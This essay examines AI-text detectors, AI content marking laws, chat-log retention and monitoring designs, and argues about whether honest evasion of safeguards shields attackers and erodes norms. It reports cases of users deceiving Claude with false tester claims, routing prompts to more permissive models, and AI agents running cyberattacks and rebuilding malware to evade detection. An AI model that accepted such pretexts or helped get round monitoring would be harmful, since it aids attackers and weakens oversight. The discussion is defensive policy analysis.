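The best detectors are much better now. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The commercial ones did better, and one, Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on text that a rewriting tool had disguised. But students don't choose which detector their university uses.

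Small error rates also add up. Suppose a student writes 40 essays herself during her degree, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays. If the errors were independent, she would have a one in three chance of at least one false accusation. At 0.1%, her chance would be about 4%. In practice the errors are likely to cluster on certain students, so most would never face an accusation and a few would face several.

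Some students who wrote their own essays now put them through rewriting tools, often sold as "humanizers", before handing them in. Others use the same tools to hide that a chatbot did the work, so the tools' popularity doesn't show how many users belong to each group. An honest student who uses one adds AI writing to an essay that had none, and may break a rule she had kept until then. Saved drafts would be a safer defence, and although they are also a log, she decides who sees them.

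### Legal duties to mark AI content

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. This should cover proofreading, but probably not translation.

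Some content also needs a label that people can see. IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, lists deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to label an AI translation that an editor has checked, though the translation may still carry the watermark.

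The EU's marking duty applies to providers and doesn't itself forbid users to remove marks. Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have forbidden anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or hide AI labels, or to supply tools for doing so. The word "maliciously" seems to leave room for honest evasion, but a photographer who relied on it would have to convince the authorities that she hadn't acted maliciously. In 2025, California passed a law that, starting in 2027, bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data.

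These laws limit what a designer can offer people with honest objections. A provider in the EU can't simply let them switch the mark off, but it can make the mark more informative and tell readers how little it proves.

### Who has reason to avoid a log

Lawyers, clinicians, journalists and companies handle other people's secrets. If a reporter asks a chatbot to summarise a leaked file, the AI company may hold a copy of the file along with her account details. A company that shares customers' data with a new supplier may have to notify every customer and rewrite its contracts.

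Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes regulated businesses' objections to the 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. Many work under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They accepted human review of what an automated system flags, but only by their own staff.

If a filter wrongly flags a lawyer's harmless request, she loses an answer, but if a system monitoring the logs wrongly flags it, a stranger may read her client's file. To limit this risk, Anthropic's standard rules bar employees from reading stored conversations by default, allow only a small group of approved reviewers to open flagged ones, and require a tamper-proof record of each access. Even so, access by a single approved reviewer may be unacceptable to a lawyer with a duty of confidentiality.

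CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data violates privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The legal claim is too sweeping, since the GDPR allows companies to store personal data if they have a legal basis and respect its limits. Anthropic says only that many customers "found it difficult" to use models with data retention.

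Most of these organisations did not need to evade anything. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the 30-day rule, says that customers eligible for zero data retention could keep using older models on their existing terms. This broke no rule, but it meant going without the newest model's abilities, which an employee may be unwilling to do. If a law firm bans the new model and a junior lawyer pastes a contract into her personal account, the AI company will have a record of it even though the firm doesn't. Anthropic's *API and data retention* confirms that its consumer plans have no zero-retention arrangement.

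### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Users also worry that a company may not be free to delete what it promised to delete. This happened to OpenAI in 2025, when The New York Times and other news organisations were suing it for copyright infringement. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, including conversations that OpenAI would normally have deleted.

In January, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused the news organisations' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a blanket duty to preserve data, citing its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws". The news organisations renewed their request and argued that the volume of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and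 separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve the logs without an order.

Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that short-lived data can affect how biased or representative the evidence is. If people who asked for whole newspaper articles deleted their chats more often than others, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was. But the order also covered people who had deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider a few days after the order, and the court refused, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

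The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the general duty to preserve logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, lifted that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the news organisations had named. Most of these domains belong to news sites, including the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, so some journalists may have less control over their deleted chats than other users do.

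In an update that October, OpenAI (2025) said it was holding the remaining data, from April to September 2025, where only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. It also said it would not turn this data over to anyone "at this time".

National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Removing names and account details protects most people, but a chat can still identify its author if it describes her job, town and illness. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs. A company can therefore face objections from users if it keeps logs and from opponents in court if it deletes them.

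There is no good public evidence on whether the order changed what people typed into ChatGPT. Some may have left out details, moved to another service or used an anonymity network, but OpenAI has published no figures that would show this. The nearest evidence is Penney's (2016) finding, in *Chilling Effects*, that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the missing readers were probably honest. But government spying may frighten people more than a copyright case does.

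### Letting customers keep the records

The most direct way to limit exposure is to keep no log, because a court can't demand records that don't exist. But Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule to catch attacks that only show up across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from the company's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

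Logs can also protect the people they record. Some of the misuse Anthropic describes involved credentials stolen from its business customers. A company wants someone to notice the unusual traffic when a thief is using its account.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 and released as a public beta in November. It separates holding the records from analysing them:

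1. The prompts and answers go to cloud storage that the customer controls. The customer encrypts them with its own keys and decides who has access.
2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
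4. The customer's own security team collects the report and investigates.

According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, and their staff can't review the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

The design meets the lawyer's main objection, because only her firm's people can follow up an alarm. It also means that the firm has a stored copy of its prompts in its own cloud account, and an opponent in a lawsuit can seek a court order for it. Under zero retention, nobody had a stored copy unless the firm made one. The firm can at least argue for its client's confidentiality itself, which ChatGPT's users couldn't easily do when the news organisations sought their chats from OpenAI.

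Customers also pay for the storage and lose some functions. Anthropic says the controls don't change how the model behaves, but its technical documentation lists restrictions. Customers can't submit new batch jobs, and those that use their own encryption key can't make the most capable models answer in a guaranteed format.

A dishonest customer is a harder problem, because if a front company uses the model to prepare attacks, warning its own security team will achieve nothing. Anthropic can still stop individual requests with its real-time classifiers, and it offers the arrangement only to eligible organisations. The design is therefore best suited to cases where the customer and Anthropic both want to catch the misuser, such as a thief, a rogue employee or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

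OpenAI handles this differently in a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a preview from August, says that OpenAI itself receives the category and severity of each alert, without the conversation, and can use them to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the relevant content in an appeal. This lets OpenAI stop a dishonest customer, but an honest one may have to reveal what she wanted to keep private to show that the alert was wrong.

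Customers also have to take much of this on trust, because OpenAI published its preview without the technical details. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't yet check the central claim, that the system finds patterns across conversations while nobody at OpenAI reads them. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. The privacy promise also has an exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them.

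In both systems the customer is usually an organisation, and its interests may differ from the user's. An employee who asks a chatbot how to report her employer's fraud is no safer if the employer controls the log, and she may even prefer that the AI company hold it.

Individual users have fewer choices. A therapist with a personal subscription to Claude can't use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and Anthropic's arrangements for protected health information don't cover her plan. She can still leave out her patient's name and anything else that would identify him. This protects the patient from anyone who later reads the log, without hiding anything the log is meant to detect.

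## How honest evasion gives cover

Honest evaders can give cover to malicious ones. There may be too many honest evaders to check, attackers can give the same excuses, and the tools and code words honest evaders use also work for attackers.

### Too many evaders to check

Suppose a company flags every user who tries to get round a safeguard and wants to know how likely a flagged user is to be malicious. Let m be the share of all users who are malicious, a the share of malicious users who evade, and h the share of honest users who evade. Malicious evaders then make up m·a of all users, and honest evaders make up (1 − m)·h, so:

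P(malicious given evasion) = m·a / (m·a + (1 − m)·h)

In a hypothetical service with a million users, 1,000 are malicious, and 600 of those evade its safety mechanisms. The share of evaders who are malicious then depends on the rate at which honest users evade.

| Honest users who evade | Honest evaders | Malicious evaders | Share of evaders who are malicious | Cases to review for each malicious one found |
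|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 249,750 | 600 | 0.24% | 417 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 600 | 1.2% | 84 |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 600 | 10.7% | 9 |

The number of malicious evaders is the same in every row. If the company's staff review 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users, they will find about 107 malicious ones when 0.5% of honest users evade, 12 when 5% do, and two or three when 25% do. Even 25% is possible if the company counts every retry as evasion, since a quarter of the weekly chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried to get past a refusal.

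A sensible company wouldn't pick cases at random, though. It would also look at what the flagged users asked for. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the number of malicious evaders for each honest one:

odds of malice = m/(1 − m) × a/h × c₁/c₂

Here c₁ is the share of malicious evaders whose requests contain some warning sign, such as an interest in breaking into a particular company, and c₂ is the share of honest evaders whose requests contain it. When 5% of honest users evade, the odds that an evader is malicious are 600 to 49,950, or about 1 to 83, before anyone reads the requests. If half the malicious evaders and one in 200 of the honest ones show the sign, the odds for an evader who shows it are a hundred times higher, about 1.2 to 1. Staff would have about 550 cases to review, and 300 of them, or 55%, would be malicious. They would miss the other 300 malicious evaders, whose requests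 look harmless.

The remaining cover comes from the 250 honest people among those 550 cases, who are more likely to be security testers than people who wanted a rude joke. If the company cut honest evasion from 5% to 0.5% by satisfying only novelists, students and people who wanted rude jokes, all 250 would still be there, and the malicious share of the cases would still be 55%. A designer who wants to reduce cover should therefore start with the honest users whose requests resemble an attacker's. In cybersecurity, those are largely the people Anthropic blocks on purpose.

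A pattern of use can be a better warning sign than any single request. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. A curious hobbyist doesn't work like that, and the sustained activity eventually exposed the group. But a security firm testing a client's network with AI agents might produce similar traffic.

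Malicious users can also provide their own cover by doing ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on eight months of investigations, links nine accounts to Russia-based freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of armed drones. They used eight of the nine only for ordinary freelance jobs. Narrowing the search doesn't always help much. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

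### Borrowed excuses

The Chinese group had to persuade the model, Claude, to take part in its attacks. The group's operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. According to Anthropic, the deception kept the group undetected long enough to launch its campaign.

A claim like this is useful evidence only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. If nine in ten real testers say they are testers and only one in ten attackers does, the claim cuts the odds of malice to a ninth of what they were. If nine in ten attackers say it too, it is no longer evidence either way, and real testers lose the simplest way to explain themselves. The claim may even count against them, as it seems to have done in Campbell and colleagues' study, where models refused students more often when the students mentioned their authorisation.

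This excuse is believable because companies do hire security testers. It would work just as well if no tester had ever evaded a safeguard, so honest evasion isn't to blame for it. The same is true of other excuses that Anthropic reports. A platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, which the company links to a technology firm in Istanbul, was presented as a defence against disinformation. A Russian procurement manager claimed that a customer wanted German magnetometers for civilian biomedical work.

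Another case does depend on people working around safeguards for good reasons. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to its models. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then wanted code that would send biology prompts to more permissive models. The developer described it to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of it. Many honest developers have trouble with excessive refusals, so the request could pass for ordinary engineering.

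In biology, the excuse may even be true. The investigation of that platform began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work can help people develop vaccines, and the application suggested that it was civilian, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors rely on this ambiguity for "plausible deniability", and that someone who openly states a harmful aim is often an amateur.

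Some researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If a scientist in such a programme got past a filter, she would sincerely believe her purpose was harmless, so her excuse would be more convincing than an attacker's.

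Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in the biology cases, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic itself doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. Its caution seems right, because the cases show that the scientists hid where they were, and that some hid what they were studying, but not why they did so. The company concludes that no classifier can reliably detect intent in such technical fields, and that it needs to know more about who is asking.

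### Shared tools and shared connections

The Chinese group wrote little malware of its own and relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Custom malware can help investigators identify its maker, but thousands of people could be behind an attack that uses common tools. The group's cover came more from honest use of these tools than from honest evasion, because most testers have permission to attack the systems they test.

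Resellers are a clearer example of how honest evasion gives cover. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in some countries, but people there can reach them through a reseller that forwards their requests from elsewhere. A programmer who does this to repair a shop's website breaks Anthropic's rules but harms no one. However, her requests arrive mixed with those of the reseller's other customers. Anthropic found one account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of those customers used Claude to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

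The programmer also helps pay for the service that hides the others. She takes a risk too, because some resellers are criminals. One group sold what it called discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Other attackers get similar cover from people who have evaded nothing. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners, so stopping all honest evasion would have made no difference to this campaign.

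The same tool can serve people on opposite sides. Iranians who want to read banned news can use a VPN, a service that routes their connection through another country. Iranian state propagandists also used VPNs to reach Claude, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. Another Iranian operator set up pages that offered censorship-circumvention tools but were designed to deliver malware to visitors in Iran, so people who need such tools also have to worry about who made them.

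### Coded spelling

On social media, people respell or replace words they expect a filter to catch. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about this. The creators expected TikTok's automated moderation to misjudge harmless videos, and altered words to avoid removal while still reaching their audience.

Once thousands of harmless creators use a deliberate misspelling, it no longer helps identify people with something to hide. It also gives people with worse intentions a vocabulary that their audience already understands.

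But they can invent their own vocabulary. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) analysed over 2.5 million Instagram posts related to eating disorders from 2011 to 2014. After Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted these disorders, users moved to altered spellings, which became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used the altered tags, and their posts contained more about self-harm. In that case an altered spelling was itself a warning sign, perhaps because the most committed users were the most willing to learn it.

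Coded vocabulary therefore provides cover only when harmless and harmful users use the same code. Neither study measured how often harmful users borrow a code from harmless ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. A filter can learn a new code word, but if it blocks everyone who uses the word, harmless creators will lose their videos again and have a reason to invent another word.

### Why privacy needs a crowd

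Some tools exist to provide cover. Tor is a free network that sends a user's traffic through several volunteer-run relays, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the website she is visiting. In *Anonymity Loves Company*, Dingledine and Mathewson (2005), two of Tor's designers, explain why such a network needs many users.

An eavesdropper may be able to see that Alice, Bob and Carol all use the network, but shouldn't be able to tell which of them is talking to Dave. The anonymity set is everyone who, as far as the eavesdropper can tell, might be talking to him. If the set has N equally likely members, a guess has a 1 in N chance of being right. Each new user therefore makes the others safer, even if they never communicate with each other.

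A large set of users is not enough to hide Alice. If the eavesdropper is 98% sure that it was her, Bob and Carol give her little cover. Dingledine and Mathewson point out that users have to behave alike to hide one another. Someone who writes about astronomy in Amharic will not be mistaken for someone who writes about botany in Basque. Unusual software settings can also make a person stand out, so giving users of a privacy tool more choices can make them less private. The same fact helps an AI company looking for attackers, since a user who asks for jokes can't hide one who asks about power stations.

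An organisation can't make its members anonymous through a network that only they use. In a presentation for the FBI, the Tor Project (2009) imagined an officer who investigates a suspect through a police-only network. The suspect sees the connection and concludes, "Looks like a cop." To avoid this, the officer has to share a network with ordinary citizens, and she can't stop criminals from using it too.

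Users of the network also have an interest in who else uses it. Dingledine and Mathewson imagine a user who becomes anonymous when a thousand Communists join her, but whom everyone now takes for a Communist. If a thousand random citizens join instead, she becomes hard to profile. Users therefore want to be joined by people more respectable than themselves, and human rights activists benefit when cancer survivors join to read about their illness in private.

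Malicious users who hide in this crowd also damage it by giving the network a bad reputation, which makes it harder to attract users and may force the network to shut down. A bad reputation also attracts powerful opponents who may be willing to expose everyone on the network to catch a few criminals. The crowd offers no protection against an opponent who can watch both ends of a connection on a fast network like Tor and match the timing of the traffic.

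Widespread evasion makes it harder for governments to find dissidents and criminals, just as it makes it harder for companies to find attackers. Anthropic banned a consultant who was using Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. One of the platform's functions was to flag people who used encryption or VPNs. Flagging VPN users would identify activists if they were the only people using VPNs, but it would be nearly useless if a fifth of the population used them to watch foreign television.

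### How many Tor users do harm

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, tried to measure what share of Tor's users use it for harm. They collected data for most of 2019 from entry nodes, the first relays that users connect to. They estimated how many users visited onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor, and how many visited the ordinary web. They treated visits to onion services as a sign of likely harmful use, because people use these services disproportionately for illicit purposes.

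On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share varied with political freedom, as rated by the American organisation Freedom House:

| Political conditions | Tor users who connected to onion services |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.8% |
| Partly free | 6.7% |
| Not free | 4.8% |

The Tor Project objected to treating onion services as harmful, pointing out that Facebook, the BBC, The New York Times and others ran onion versions of their sites to protect readers and help them get round censorship. Later, in March 2025, the security engineer Alec Muffett noted that The New York Times was closing its onion service. In August he noted that The Guardian still had one.

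Lindner, the study's co-author, replied to this kind of criticism in the blog post *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* He accepts that some onion services are harmless and some of the ordinary web is harmful, but thinks it naive to deny that most onion traffic goes to harmful content. Other research partly supports him. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 analysis in which 206 of 1,171 onion services (17.6%) shared child sexual abuse material, but it also cites measurements that found these sites to be the most visited.

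The 6.7% could still be too high or too low, because it counts someone who reads the BBC's onion site as a likely wrongdoer and someone who uses Tor to attack an ordinary website as harmless. But harmful users would be the majority only if the true figure were more than seven times as high. The estimate also doesn't measure damage, and a small share of users can do a great deal of it by distributing images of child abuse.

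Lindner emphasises that the harms and benefits fall in different places. Iran, Russia and China are among the countries with the most Tor users. The overwhelming majority of these users visit the ordinary web, where Tor lets them read news largely free of surveillance. More of the potential harm is in rich, free countries.

Still, people elsewhere could be hurt if users in free countries stopped using Tor. A website that a Russian dissident visits through Tor can see only that someone has come through Tor, so a German who uses it to avoid advertisers helps to hide her. Her own internet provider may see that she is connecting to Tor, and there she depends more on other users in Russia for cover.

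The 2013 analysis concluded that support for developing onion services should stop. That would be narrower than closing Tor, since on Jardine and colleagues' figures more than nine in ten users don't visit onion services on a given day. But it would also affect newspapers that use onion services to receive documents from anonymous sources. A designer can sometimes remove a function that attracts harmful users and still keep most of the other users.

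### How websites treat Tor users

Many Tor users reach a website from the same internet address, that of the last relay in the chain, so honest users give cover to any who attack the site. The site owner's simplest defence is to block that address or make everyone who uses it solve a puzzle, which also hinders the honest users.

Counts of requests make Tor look far worse than counts of users. In 2016 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said that 94% of the requests it received through Tor were malicious, including automated spam and attempts to find weaknesses. Tor's developers disputed the figure. Even if it was correct, most users could still be harmless, because a single program can send thousands of requests. Server owners reasonably care about requests, but when they block a Tor address, they also block the harmless users who share it.

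Wikipedia has tried to block edits through Tor since 2005, but some have got through. *Are Anonymity-Seekers Just Like Everybody Else?* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2020) compared these edits with those of other contributors. Other editors were more likely to undo the Tor users' edits, but the edits were otherwise similar in quality to those of other unregistered users and of newcomers with accounts. Wikipedia can't easily see what it loses by blocking Tor users, because a successful block leaves no edit to evaluate.

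Researchers have proposed schemes that deal with abusers individually, either by limiting an abusive user's access to a site or by removing her anonymity. Ahmad (2020), in *Addressing Anonymous Abuses*, surveyed 75 Tor users about how such schemes would affect their behavior. A scheme that only limits access seems safer for dissidents, because it gives no one the power to identify them. If a scheme can unmask users, dissidents would have to trust whoever decides what counts as abuse, and a government may call criticism abuse.

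### Whether attackers need the cover

Skilled attackers may not need honest evaders' activity in the logs to hide their own. They can steal keys, open accounts under false names, and adapt when detected. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer did.

Cover is still useful to skilled attackers, though. The Chinese group had a state behind it and chose a common excuse and common tools, presumably because they took little effort and worked. Less skilled attackers have fewer alternatives, and AI has made them more dangerous. The hacktivist with the stolen keys appears to have worked alone, and got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. If more people with few resources can do this much damage, it is worth reducing cover even when it helps only the less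 skilled.

Honest evaders may also offset some of the cover they give by reporting weaknesses. Anthropic lists its bounty programme and rapid response among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Even a low reporting rate can help if enough people find the same flaw. If 100 honest users find it and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that the company will receive at least one report. Without those users, the company might learn of the flaw only after an attack.

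The benefit depends on whether the report arrives before an attacker finds the flaw and whether the company can fix it. Attackers can also use the reporting system. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. The attacker also appears to have gathered other people's reports to help plan attacks.

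A company can get much of the same benefit by giving testers permission, and it then knows which accounts are theirs. But some users discover a flaw by accident while rewording a question, and the company can't recruit them in advance. If such a user expects a ban for admitting what she did, she has a good reason to keep quiet, and the flaw remains for the next person to find.

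## Whether honest evasion erodes norms

Even if honest evaders hid nobody, they could still do harm by eroding norms. This worry combines three premises:

1. People copy evasion that they see.
2. A rule that people feel is unjust weakens their respect for other rules.
3. A habit of harmless evasion makes harmful evasion easier.

The premises about copying and habit blame the evader, but the premise about unjust rules blames whoever made the rule.

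### Copying what others do

In *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg describe six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one, they attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley without a bin, so that each cyclist had to take the flyer away or litter. The share who littered was 33% when the walls were clean and 69% when they were covered in graffiti despite a sign forbidding it. The other experiments used different rules, and each involved between 93 and 154 people.

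| Sign that others had broken a rule | What people then did | Share without the sign | Share with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Littered | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence against police orders | Used a forbidden entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Littered | 30% | 58% |
| The sound of illegal fireworks | Littered | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a postbox | Stole an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
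| Litter around a postbox | Stole an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

Most of these people saw one kind of rule-breaking and committed another, so they weren't copying what they saw. Keizer and colleagues think that seeing others ignore a rule weakens people's wish to behave properly, so convenience and greed influence them more. The researchers chose rules they considered legitimate, so unfair rules don't explain the results.

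Other researchers have doubted the findings. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) lists possible observer bias, the lack of a protocol for scoring behaviour, and repeated testing that makes chance findings more likely. The theft results are particularly fragile. Keizer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047 for the effect of litter around the postbox on theft, but the usual two-sided test on their figures gives about 0.06, just short of significance.

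Larger studies found weaker effects. For *Revisiting Broken Windows* (2017), Volker ran 84 field experiments on 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and concluded that the effect was smaller than originally thought. For *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (2017), Lanfear analysed how 2,786 passers-by in Seattle reacted to a lost letter with a visible $5 note. They were no more likely to steal the letter when there was graffiti and rubbish around, but they were less likely to post it for its owner. Researchers at Northeastern University reviewed the evidence and, according to a news item on Architexturez, found that disorder in a neighbourhood doesn't cause people to break the law at all. That seems too strong for minor offences such as littering, where Volker's results point to a small effect.

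The evidence for direct copying is stronger. In Munich, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2014), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, watched 187 pedestrians at red lights when no traffic was coming. About 18% crossed when nobody else was doing so, and 45% crossed when they could see someone else cross. The other jaywalkers seem to have been ordinary passers-by, so something about the moment, such as a long wait, may have encouraged everyone to cross. But Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following*, also found that examples of violations triggered more violations, in an experimental task that gave people a strong incentive to break a rule.

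Keuschnigg and Wolbring cite the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who argued that norm violations may not spread if people don't know how common they are. Other people can see a pedestrian cross the road, but someone who gets past a chatbot's filter usually does so alone. If norms erode because people copy the violations they know about, a user who posts about her evasion does more damage than one who keeps quiet.

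Observers also usually can't tell whether an evader had a good reason, and may conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that societies use inflexible rules partly to manage this ambiguity. On that view, honest evasion does harm even when everyone would approve of the particular case, because most observers never learn the details.

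### Unjust rules and respect for other rules

In *Flouting the Law* (2005), Nadler tested whether an unjust law makes people more willing to break unrelated ones. She gave 98 students six news stories, three of which described laws on seizing property, taxing income and searching rented homes. She randomly assigned the students to read versions that made these laws look either fair or unfair. All the students then estimated, in what they believed was a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as speeding or taking office supplies home.

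Students who had read about unfair laws said they were more willing to break the law than those who had read about fair ones. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, between a small and a medium effect. Among individual offences, only the difference for copying software was statistically significant at the usual level. The students were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. No group read neutral stories, so the unfair laws may have lowered respect for the law or the fair ones may have raised it.

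Nadler then tried to measure behaviour with a mock trial. She showed 228 students a television report about David Cash, who walked away while his friend attacked a seven-year-old girl. The friend went on to murder her. Some students read that Cash went to prison for a year, and others read that he went unpunished. They then judged a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping trolley and faced life in prison because of earlier convictions. The judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so Nadler counted an acquittal as flouting the law.

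Whether Cash went free made no significant difference overall. The students acquitted the homeless man 43% of the time if Cash had gone free and 41% if he hadn't. Women acquitted more often after the unjust outcome and men less often, which Nadler had not expected.

She repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, and this time the result fitted her theory. Of those who read about the unjust outcome, 39% acquitted, compared with 16% of those who read about the just one and 24% of those who read nothing about Cash. However, neither the 39% nor the 16% differed significantly from the 24%, so it is again unclear whether injustice did any damage. Acquittal is also an odd measure of disrespect for rules, because people upset by one injustice may refuse to send a man to prison for life over a trolley out of greater concern for justice, without respecting the law any less.

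Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, looked for actual misbehaviour. Students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late abortion, and the experimenters secretly tracked whether they returned the pens they had borrowed. Among students who read that the court had convicted the doctor, 25% of those with strong pro-choice convictions kept their pen, against 4% of those without a strong moral view. These percentages fit three people out of 12 and one out of 28, so one more returned pen would have changed the result.

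In a second study, 106 people wrote about someone else's immoral act, about a time they were angry, or about a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn more. Tails came up in 76% of reports after the immoral act, 63% after anger and 60.5% after the typical Tuesday. Mullen and Nadler compared each group with the 50% that honest reporting would produce, and only the immoral-act group differed significantly. But the percentages correspond to 19 of 25 people in that group and 26 of 43 in the Tuesday group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

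The evidence that injustice in one place weakens respect for rules elsewhere is therefore suggestive at best. It also doesn't show that honest evasion erodes norms, because the participants in these experiments learned about an unfair law, a disturbing verdict or an immoral act, but never about a well-meaning person getting round a bad rule.

### Evasion as a symptom

The psychologist Tom Tyler's work on legitimacy supports a rival explanation, in which unfair rules make people lose respect for an authority, which leads to evasion. According to Nadler's summary of Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), people comply with everyday laws, such as those on littering and parking, mainly because they think the forbidden conduct is wrong or because they think the law in general deserves to be obeyed. In later work, Tyler found that people trust police and courts more when these use fair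 procedures.

Nadler also describes Paul Robinson and John Darley's theory that a law with a reputation for forbidding only wrongful things can guide people even when they can't see the harm for themselves. This matters for safety because a user who trusts a filter may similarly accept a block on a chemistry question that looks harmless to her. If the same filter has just stopped her from asking about giraffes, she has less reason to think the block prevents a harm she can't see.

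People seem to have some respect for rules to begin with. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants, in which 55–70% obeyed an arbitrary rule in the basic version even though obeying left them worse off. Molleman told the University of Amsterdam (2025), in *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching*, that people act partly from "a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". A designer whose safety mechanism produces many false positives may be eroding respect that users already had.

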